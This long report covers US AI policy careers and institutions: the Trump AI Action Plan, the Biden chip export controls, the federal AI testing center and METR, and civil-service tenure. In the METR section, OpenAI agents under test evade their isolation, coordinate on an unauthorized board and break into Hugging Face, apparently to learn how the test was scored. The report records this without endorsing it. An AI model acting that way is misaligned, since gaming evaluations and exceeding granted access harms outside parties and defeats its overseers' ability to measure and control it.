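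An adviser with five minutes cannot properly check a document that an agency spent weeks preparing. Ball recalls memos with recommendations he had two hours to approve, without the background he needed to judge them. He considers this proof that a "deep state" of career officials does what it wants. A less hostile explanation is that the officials had a real deadline and knew the subject better than he did. Either way, whoever wrote the memo probably had more influence over the policy than the adviser who approved it.

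The lack of time also makes it hard to develop new ideas. Ball wanted a section on agriculture but never found enough proposals he felt confident about. He did most of the research for the plan before he joined the government, and he advises newcomers to arrive with their policies largely worked out. Before taking the job, someone who wants the government to prepare for an AI system that escapes its developer's control should work out what each agency would have to do.

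Ball suspects that he knew more about the leading AI companies when he was outside government. He had friends among their researchers, but once he was an official, the companies' policy staff wanted to sit in on conversations and keep to a script. The Paperwork Reduction Act also got in the way, because it requires officials to go through a formal approval process before asking more than nine companies or people for the same information.

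### Why Ball left

Ball gave three reasons in the departure letter he published in Hyperdimensional. He wasn't sure he was the best person to manage the plan's implementation, and he thought the president deserved someone who was. He believed he could contribute more to AI policy from outside government, where he could publish his ideas and hear criticism of them. He and his wife were also expecting their first child within months.

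Ball denied that anyone had pushed him out or that he disagreed with the administration's policies. Departing officials have reasons to say this, but his explanation fits the rest of his account. The plan asks the intelligence agencies to monitor what China's leading AI companies can do. Getting the agencies to do this takes someone they already trust, and Ball had barely worked with them. He became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and later joined OpenAI.

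Ball became known partly as a critic of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and reducing catastrophic risk is not his main cause. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him on a podcast, calls the Action Plan "broadly accelerationist" but praises its support for risk assessment, model evaluations and research into how AI models work internally. Ball thinks Republicans may become more receptive to AI safety than Democrats, because people who worry about chatbots' political values soon ask whether anyone can control what an AI system does.

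Ball's case shows that one person can write much of a strategy when the president has asked for it. But he already agreed with the president's objectives, and an adviser whose main goal was to slow AI development would have had a much harder time. Ball warns that staff who substitute their own judgment for the president's will accomplish little.

### Buchanan and the chip export controls

Buchanan also had his main idea before he joined the Biden White House in 2021. As a Georgetown University professor, he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that computing power, more than data, would decide the AI competition with China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he was hired under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act by Jason Matheny, a senior White House official who had founded the Georgetown center where Buchanan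 worked. The article is critical and points out that Matheny and the staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

At the NSC, Buchanan belonged to a small group, including Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, that wanted the United States to stop selling China the chips used to train advanced AI. The group saw that America and its partners controlled the supply chain, and took its case to the national security adviser and the president. After what Buchanan calls "a lot of bureaucratic process", the administration announced the export controls on 7 October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rules.

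The Netherlands and Japan later joined the United States in restricting chipmaking equipment. Buchanan says he deserves no personal credit for this. The administration kept tightening the rules, and in December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

Ball worked for a rival administration but has heard a similar story about White House influence on the Biden export rules. He says the Trump White House is more inclined to let Commerce write its own rules. His plan called for better enforcement of the chip controls but did not say how strict they should be. An adviser who cared about chip exports therefore probably had more influence in 2022 than in 2025.

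### What lasted

The chip controls stayed in place after Biden left office, but in a weaker form. In July 2025 the Trump administration lifted a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, oversaw a broader loosening of the Biden-era limits, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*.

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did much worse. It required large AI developers and cloud providers to share safety tests (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*). Buchanan said in December 2024 that agencies had met all of the order's requirements on time. He knew Trump had promised to revoke it but expected "far more continuity than not continuity" in the policies themselves. Trump revoked the order within about two days of taking office.

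Voluntary testing of AI models lasted longer. Buchanan stressed that the AI Safety Institute could not force companies to do anything, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to let it examine their models before release. In an interview excerpted in the forum post *The Government Knows A.G.I. is Coming*, he says the administration built institutions like it to help whoever governed next. The institute survived as the federal testing center. In May 2026 Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan helped get Google, Microsoft and xAI to agree to give the government early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*.

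Buchanan's influence on energy policy is harder to trace. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI directing the chief of staff's office to study obstacles to supplying more power for AI. By the time of the CSIS interview, Buchanan had 42 days left in office. Biden also issued a 30-page order on building AI data centers on federal land, but Trump rescinded it. Ball welcomed the reduced focus on federal land because he thought land was not the real bottleneck. Yet in September 2025 the Energy Department asked companies to propose AI data centers at its Idaho laboratory and required each proposal to include a security plan. Similar ideas had appeared in both the Biden order and think-tank proposals, so the request doesn't show who deserves the credit.

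A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but it takes more effort to close a testing center that companies find useful or abandon export controls that allies have joined. This explanation fits which policies lasted and which didn't, though a handful of policies can't prove it. Starting early also helps. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Buchanan says the administration had little time to build on the October 2024 memorandum, which encouraged AI companies to protect their models from theft.

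The Action Plan has faced an easier test, because the president who ordered it is still in office. Within weeks of its release, agencies were citing it to justify their work, including projects it hadn't directly requested. But by June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had become worried about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that could find security flaws in software. Some officials began to reconsider the light-touch approach, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. The June order on AI and cybersecurity responded to those worries, though it remained voluntary for companies. In September, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) still described Trump's AI doctrine as accelerationist.

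### Authorship and influence

Public credit is a poor measure of an adviser's influence. Ball says many people contributed to the Action Plan, and The Spokesman-Review describes Krishnan as one of its architects. The newspaper also says he helped draft a series of orders that summer, including one against "woke" AI that Ball lists among those signed at the launch. Both men may have done a lot of the work.

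Biden's 2023 order had even more contributors. He reviewed it with his aides in an Oval Office meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and took 70, according to Fortune (2023). His cabinet and his science advisory council had each discussed AI at two meetings. Former President Obama also helped draft the order, according to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Buchanan said "we" rather than "I" when he listed the administration's achievements, including the order and voluntary commitments from 15 companies, in *Exclusive interview White House special advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (Washington AI Network, 2024).

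The government would have published an AI Action Plan without Ball, since Trump had already ordered one. It would almost certainly have favored American dominance in AI, which was the goal Trump set. In February 2025, before he joined the White House, Ball made notes for the government's public consultation on the plan, and he says they were already "pretty close" to the published version. If he had stayed outside government, his response would have been one of about 10,000, and someone else would have decided which ideas to use.

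Ball's counterfactual impact was therefore probably on the plan's details and form. Another author might have given more space to federal land, or left out the suggestion to explore ways of verifying where AI chips are. Ball also says that most government strategies only describe AI's promise and risks, while his set out what agencies could do next. If he is right, another author might have written a plan that agencies found much easier to ignore.

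The case that Buchanan's group made a difference is stronger, because no president had ordered the chip controls before the group argued for them, and AI was not yet a major concern in Washington. Someone else might well have proposed similar rules after ChatGPT drew attention to AI, but a year's delay would have given China more time to buy advanced chips. Still, Buchanan was one of several people making the argument, and the controls might have gone ahead without him.

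Neither man carried out his policy alone. Commerce staff had to write and enforce the export rules. Ball considers implementation the hard part of the Action Plan, and he left within weeks of its launch. He says implementation depends on sustained interest from senior White House officials, deadlines, and someone who can ask the chief of staff to intervene when an agency stalls. A planned presidential visit can also get a project finished, and Ball suggests using one to speed up a high-security data center or a military test site for drones. He might have become better at implementation if he had stayed, but he doubted it.

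### Sacks, Krishnan and access to the president

Krishnan's title was almost the same as Ball's. Trump named him senior policy adviser for AI at OSTP in December 2024 and said he would work closely with Sacks, according to India Today NE's *Trump appoints Sriram Krishnan as senior policy advisor for AI*. But Krishnan was a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a close ally of Elon Musk, and he joined Trump on trips to promote technology deals. Trump said publicly that "certainly on AI" things would not function well without him.

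That access had limits. Krishnan helped write an executive order to restrict state AI laws, but a draft leaked and set off weeks of argument. Prominent Trump supporters objected that the order would stop states from protecting children online and regulating data centers, and the administration weakened the text before Trump signed it. Ball had kept his full plan from most agencies, partly to avoid such a leak.

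Sacks influenced policy even after leaving his post. As a special government employee, he could work no more than 130 days in any 12-month period, and in March 2026 he said he had reached the limit. He moved to a council of outside science and technology advisers that can only make recommendations. He then persuaded Trump to delay the June order, arguing that voluntary review could turn into a requirement to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

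Trump signed the order weeks later. It gave the government access up to 30 days before a model's release, instead of 90. The Spokesman-Review presents this as a compromise and does not say who proposed the shorter period, so Sacks may not be solely responsible for it. Still, he delayed an executive order by talking to the president, while Ball had needed months of negotiation to get agencies to accept recommendations.

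Leaving government can even make this kind of influence easier, because former officials no longer face the same rules on conflicts of interest. Musk, who had left his government role a year earlier, also spoke to Trump by phone about the order. When Krishnan left at the end of June 2026, he planned to start an institution to influence technology policy from outside government. Sacks said he would keep working with the White House as an outside adviser.

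These cases are partly discouraging for people worried about catastrophic risk, because they can apply for a job like Ball's, but that wouldn't give them Sacks's relationship with the president. In September 2026, when Trump was about to get another AI adviser, Gold (2026) saw little reason to think the newcomer would change the narrative on AI safety (*New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*). That was an opinion, but any new adviser would have to compete with people who could already phone the president.

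## Technical safety work inside and outside the federal testing center

An engineer who has built a good test for a dangerous AI capability can run it at the federal testing center, at an independent evaluator, or on an AI company's safety team. The test might be the same in all three places, but the jobs differ in which models the engineer can test, how much computing power is available, who may read the results, and whether anyone has to act on them.

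### Access to models

A company's safety team can examine a model during training and study its internal workings as well as its answers. Outsiders need the company's permission, unless it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download and run such an "open-weight" model.

The federal testing center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It gets closed American models through voluntary agreements, first with Anthropic and OpenAI and, since May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take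 part, and the center can test in classified settings. By 5 May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

Classified testing is hard to do outside the federal testing center. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator may have to compare its answers with information that a private organization can't legally hold.

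METR, a California nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own, has to negotiate access with each developer. The federal center has no more formal power to get access, since companies can refuse it too, but a company that sells to federal agencies or remembers Lutnick's order to Anthropic probably finds the center harder to turn down.

### Money and computing power

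The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and overhead, 40 employees would use the center's entire $10 million, leaving nothing for computers.

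A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year, about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment in committee to provide that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

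Kratsios, the OSTP director, told the committee on 22 July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the center to attract highly talented people for temporary "tours of duty".

That suits researchers who don't want a government career. It also means the center would keep losing the people who understand its tests, so it would need software and records that let a newcomer take over quickly.

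The budget limits some kinds of work more than others. Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, so a small team can measure whether a model helps with hacking. To learn whether a different training method would make a large model more honest, a team has to train large models, which few organizations outside the AI companies can afford. Safety researchers at a company have access to its computers, though they compete for them with colleagues building the next product.

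### How the center tested GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The center, then called CAISI, finished its assessment 22 days later. It needed no agreement with Z.ai because staff could download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Staff ran GLM-5.2 on the center's own cloud servers and first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check their setup.

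For comparison they ran leading American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the capability tests they used versions of these models without the outer layer of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The models' own training to refuse stayed in place. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores on nine benchmarks, including these four:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
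|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, public | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench, private | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench, public | Turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code engine into an attack | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| PUMaC 2024, public | Solve high-school competition math problems | 95.5% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

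Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by less than 6 percentage points on the public coding benchmark, but by 36 on PortBench. The benchmarks contain different tasks, which may explain part of the difference between these results. But developers can also tune a model for a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. They can't do that with PortBench, because the center wrote it and keeps it private. Someone who builds such a test gives the government a way to check a developer's claims.

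To combine the results, the center borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The center then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. When CAISI (2026) evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gave DeepSeek a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

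The center uses these scores to estimate how far Chinese developers lag behind. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A single score can hide uneven abilities, so the center also scored hacking skill separately. GLM-5.2's hacking score was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model only four months older.

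GLM-5.2's safeguards were also uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Better safeguards would have had a limited effect, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove them.

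The center couldn't do anything about GLM-5.2 itself, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Later in July, NDTV cited an Axios report that the administration was exploring ways to restrict Chinese open models. The assessment may have contributed to that, but another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had just released a stronger model, Kimi K3, which was also attracting attention.

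### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR published its account on 26 August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

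The investigators had to establish what the agents did, how they coordinated and why, none of which a benchmark score would have shown. The same problem arises on a smaller scale. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

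On 18 August, eight days before METR's investigation came out, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Afterward, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic promoted the use of independent evaluators, and in September their companies signed the White House accord that provides for outside audits. METR's work may have strengthened the case for such audits, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the attack itself and the other incidents that AI companies disclosed that year.

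The GLM-5.2 assessment informed officials about a product they didn't control. METR's findings had a more direct use because they described a failure inside OpenAI, which could change its procedures the next day. But METR could do this work only because OpenAI cooperated, and a company with more to hide might not have cooperated.

### What the public could read

The center used to publish more about American models. In late 2024 it published two joint reports with the British institute on pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Most of its later public evaluations covered Chinese models. It also published guidance for other evaluators, such as a paper on the statistics of AI testing, according to NIST's list of the center's updates.

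There are conflicting accounts of what happened in 2026. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials including Cairncross told the center in June to stop publishing assessments until the administration had carried out Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity. The summary is unsigned and relies mainly on a Wall Street Journal article.

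If officials gave that instruction, it didn't stop every release. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. Six days later it published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which it updated on 12 August. In that assessment, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

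In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. By 8 November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research altogether. Publication most likely narrowed to Chinese models in June and ended some time after mid-August. The assessments of Chinese models were easier to release because they exposed no American company's secrets and showed American models in the lead.

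The Standing also says that the center had published more than 40 evaluations before the halt. NIST said only that the center had completed them, and NIST's list shows far fewer public ones. Most of the center's findings were therefore confidential even before June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

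The government has also kept its voluntary framework for testing advanced models private. The White House finalized the framework in August but hadn't released the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

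A researcher who mainly wants to warn the public should be wary of joining the center now. METR can publish under its own name, though developers may ask for confidentiality in return for access. A company's safety team can publish what the company approves. Joint work with the British institute gives the center's staff another way to reach readers, because the institute can release its own findings.

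### Who can delay a release

The center measures what a model can do, but other officials decide how to respond. Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

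The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, advises on the design of this process. But the order does not list NIST among the bodies the NSA director consults about individual models. An engineer who wants to influence decisions about these models might have more effect at the NSA than at the center, although almost all the work would be secret.

A developer can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government could miss risks if it defines covered models too narrowly or reviews them too briefly.

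The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. If the government adopted this proposal, technical people could do classified evaluations without becoming federal employees.

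The strongest action in 2026 was Commerce Secretary Lutnick's block on Anthropic's two models. It lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick lifted it and said the company had addressed the government's concerns, NDTV reports. The center is part of his department, so its staff could in principle inform such a decision. Yet in July the White House listed the Commerce Department but not the center as a participant in Gold Eagle, its program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities.

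METR can cause a delay only by persuading a company or alarming the public. A company's safety team can't overrule management, but it can raise a problem before release, when the problem is easiest to fix. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop part of its own training without waiting for a law or an agency. An employee who finds a serious flaw may therefore get a model changed faster than a federal evaluator could, if management listens.

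### Moving the center toward the White House

The October plan would move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, a White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

On the favorable reading, this fixes the weakness that Gold Eagle exposed. A test result is more useful if the person who ran the test can explain it to the president's advisers the same day. The extra prominence and money that supporters hope for would also help the center, which has had no permanent director since July.

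Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, has a broader concern. He told the Associated Press that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, which pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Nobody has shown publicly that an official changed a test result. The growing secrecy is stronger evidence for Toh's concern than for altered findings, but it also makes altered findings harder to detect. Someone considering a job at the testing center could ask whether evaluators write their own conclusions, who can edit them, and whether staff may record disagreement. The plan also lost one of its two managers when Cairncross left the government in November.

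### Research or policy

The case for staying in technical research begins with comparative advantage, the idea that people should do the work in which their lead over others is largest. Technically trained people often hear that they should move into policy, where technical knowledge is rare. But if a machine-learning researcher would do a policy job 10% better than the next-best candidate and a research job twice as well as the runner-up, the policy job would have to matter more than ten times as much to be the better choice. These numbers are invented, and few people can estimate their own, but someone with rare technical skills still needs a strong reason to stop using them.

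Those skills are also scarce. Kratsios's testimony is good evidence of this, because he was describing the government's own trouble in hiring evaluators.

Research is also less vulnerable to elections than most policy. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A published method stays available to anyone, whoever is president. When the center tested GLM-5.2, for example, it used Inspect, a testing toolkit from the British institute, and ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed.

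AI progress can make evaluations obsolete. All five models in the GLM-5.2 assessment scored at least 95% on each of its three math benchmarks, so those tests are no longer much use for telling which model is better. People who build evaluations should expect to replace them often.

The main reply from people in policy is that a test protects people only if companies have to use it. Even a very good test may have no effect if the companies with the riskiest models ignore it. The Associated Press compares AI with cars. Government researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national safety standards, and manufacturers can't opt out. An AI company, however, can decline an evaluation or stop working with an outside evaluator.

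Officials can't require a safety test that doesn't exist yet, and the field has no standard way to check whether AI agents are safe. If Congress ordered every developer to prove that its agents are safe, companies would have to choose their own evidence. For now, a researcher who develops a reliable test for agents would probably contribute more than another official calling for one. Once such a test existed, an official who could make it mandatory would matter more.

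### When AI does part of the research

AI systems have begun to take over some of this work, which could change the comparison. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. They cover AI research and development in general, so they don't show how much safety research Claude can lead.

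If the trend extends to safety research, skill in writing code and running experiments will become less scarce. The ability to choose a good question and notice a misleading result should stay valuable for longer. An engineer whose main strength is building things quickly would then have less reason to choose technical work because such skills are scarce, and policy work would become more attractive by comparison.

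Automation would probably also widen the gap between employers. A company can assign its newest unreleased model to safety research and run thousands of copies. The center and METR would have to rely on whatever models they can get and pay for, and a budget of $10 million doesn't buy much computing time. But a small team gains a lot from any tool that saves labor. The center already has an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model, and has used it to test GLM-5.2.

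Safety teams also need a way to trust research that AI systems produce. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while being tested, and they coordinated on a board that nobody had approved. A company that lets similar agents design its safety tests needs people to check the agents' work, but the company has a commercial incentive to accept favorable results. Outside evaluators don't have that incentive, so automation may make their judgment more valuable, though it also makes their engineering easier to replace.

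## How long people keep government posts

How easily the government can remove someone depends mostly on the type of appointment. The president can dismiss political appointees at any time without giving a reason. Civil servants start on probation, usually for a year, during which an agency can dismiss them with little procedure and few grounds for appeal.

After probation, two chapters of federal law limit how agencies can dismiss employees. Chapter 43 covers poor performance and gives employees a chance to improve before an agency can remove them. Chapter 75 covers misconduct and most other grounds, and it requires advance notice and an opportunity to respond. A dismissed employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes between agencies and their staff, and then to a federal appeals court.

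Managers seldom remove tenured staff for poor performance. The Department of Health and Human Services has about 90,000 employees and removed five tenured staff for this reason in fiscal year 2022, four in 2023 and seven in 2024, according to OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations*.

Fixed-term staff are employed until an agreed date, and the agency needs no reason to let the job lapse. Fellows and borrowed staff depend on an agreement that the host office can usually end early, but a borrowed professor has a job to go back to. Axios reported that Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, joined the AI Safety Institute in 2024 on public service leave from his university.

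### Schedule Policy/Career

In 2026 the administration removed most of these protections from thousands of senior career officials through Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career jobs that influence policy. Trump had created an earlier version, Schedule F, in October 2020, but the Biden administration repealed it before any agency had moved a post into it.

OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the final rule, took effect on 9 March 2026. It applies to career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Agencies propose posts, OPM reviews the proposals, and the president decides. An employee whose post goes into the schedule loses:

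- the chance to improve, the advance notice and the right to respond before a dismissal
- the right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board
- access to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers from outside the employee's agency.

Employees also can't appeal the decision to put their post in the schedule. But they keep their pay, and agencies still have to fill these posts on merit. OPM says agencies may not ask for a pledge of loyalty to the president, and that these officials aren't expected to leave when he does.

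Supporters of the change argue that voters elect a president to carry out a program, and that officials who can delay it without consequences undermine the election. Kupor wrote that there were "many clear examples" of employees resisting or slowing the president's policies. Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, replied that the government could use the category to replace experts with political supporters. Both statements are in FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*.

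The rule bans political discrimination, so the dispute is largely about who enforces the ban. Each agency handles complaints from its own staff. National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) objects that the official who decides a complaint may be a presidential appointee who reports to the head of the agency. OPM has promised to review what agencies do, but the president can also fire its director at will. An evaluator who believed she was fired over an unwelcome test result would have to persuade the department that fired her.

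OPM received 40,500 comments on the proposed rule, of which 94% opposed it and about 5% supported it. Commenters on federal rules aren't a representative sample, but OPM had to address their arguments, and whether it did so properly is now an issue in court.

### Which posts moved

On 3 June 2026 Trump signed the order that moved employees into Schedule Policy/Career, which the rule alone had not done. The order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026), gave agencies seven days to tell the people affected. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's 229-page appendix. About 8,000 people hold them, or 16% of the 50,000 that OPM had first estimated. According to Kupor, 97% of the positions are at grade 15 of the General Schedule or above.

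OMB is the most exposed of the offices that matter for AI policy. It listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, including some at grades 13 and 14. The Commerce Department was among the five departments with the most listed positions. Its AI evaluators may not have lost their protection, because most of the listed jobs involve managing people, budgets or hiring. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed epidemiologists and health scientists, so technical jobs can be listed too.

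Bednar, a law professor who opposes the schedule, thinks the administration began with senior managers because their inclusion is the easiest to defend in court. He expects the administration to add more posts if it wins. Agencies have to review their jobs at least once a year for possible additions.

The change makes 80,000 Hours' case for aiming at senior posts harder to act on. A career official could once be both influential and hard to dismiss, but promotion to the top grade may now take away the protection earned in lower grades. Extra pay only partly offsets this. The June order tells agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for employees in the schedule, but newcomers to these posts can't get recruitment or relocation incentives. An agency also doesn't owe severance pay to someone it dismisses for poor performance or misconduct, provided it states that reason in writing.

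Job announcements should state whether a post is in the schedule, so applicants can find out before they apply.

### The lawsuits

Unions and whistleblower groups have sued to block the schedule. Most of their cases were on hold until Trump moved actual posts, and could proceed in June 2026. One argument is about the wording of federal law, which since 1978 has denied the usual protections to certain officials in posts that influence policy. The Biden administration said in 2024 that this meant only political appointees, but OPM now says it can include career staff.

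The other main argument is constitutional. Tenured employees have a property interest in their jobs, and the plaintiffs say the government can't take away their tenure without notice and a hearing. Bednar takes these claims seriously and hopes the lower courts will block the schedule, but he expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile.

A separate group of court cases could affect career staff outside the schedule. These cases concern "Article II" firings, in which the administration skips the legal procedures and relies on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In October, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled such firings unlawful (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). He wrote that the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". In December, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's case go forward (Wagner, 2026, *Judge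 allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

Neither dispute involves AI staff. But if higher courts accept the administration's theory, a tenured engineer at the testing center could become almost as easy to dismiss as an appointee.

### Threatened and actual cuts in 2025

Announced layoffs don't reliably show how many people lost their jobs. In February 2025 the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, including some at the AI Safety Institute. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably still on probation. There is no good public count of how many of them were then dismissed.

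The difference can be large. During that autumn's 43-day government shutdown, about 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including Commerce, received layoff notices, but a federal judge blocked the layoffs and the agencies took back the people who had already left. In September 2026 the administration settled with the unions and agreed to withdraw its guidance authorizing layoffs during shutdowns, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*. Agencies must now give the unions 30 days' notice before making such cuts.

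Actual staff losses across the government were still very large, and included the mass dismissal of probationary employees. McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, reports that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. That figure covers whole agencies, so it doesn't show how many AI specialists the government lost, and it doesn't separate dismissals from resignations. The Associated Press reports that people have also left the testing center.

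### Who has led the testing center

The center has changed leaders much more often than a career official would expect. Most of the start dates below come from announcements, so the leaders may have started work somewhat later.

| Name | Post | Started | Left | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | February 2024 | February 2025 | About a year |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | February 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
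| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | April 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | April 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | April 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | April 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | April 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
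| Collin Burns | Director | April 2026 | April 2026 | Four days, according to press reports |
| Chris Fall | Director | April 2026 | July 2026 | About three months |
| Arvind Raman | Acting director | July 2026 | Still acting on 8 November 2026 | More than three months by then |

FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the names and posts of the 2024 team. The Commerce Department announced their arrival with praise from the Commerce Secretary. Agencies rarely publicize departures this way, which is why many end dates are unclear.

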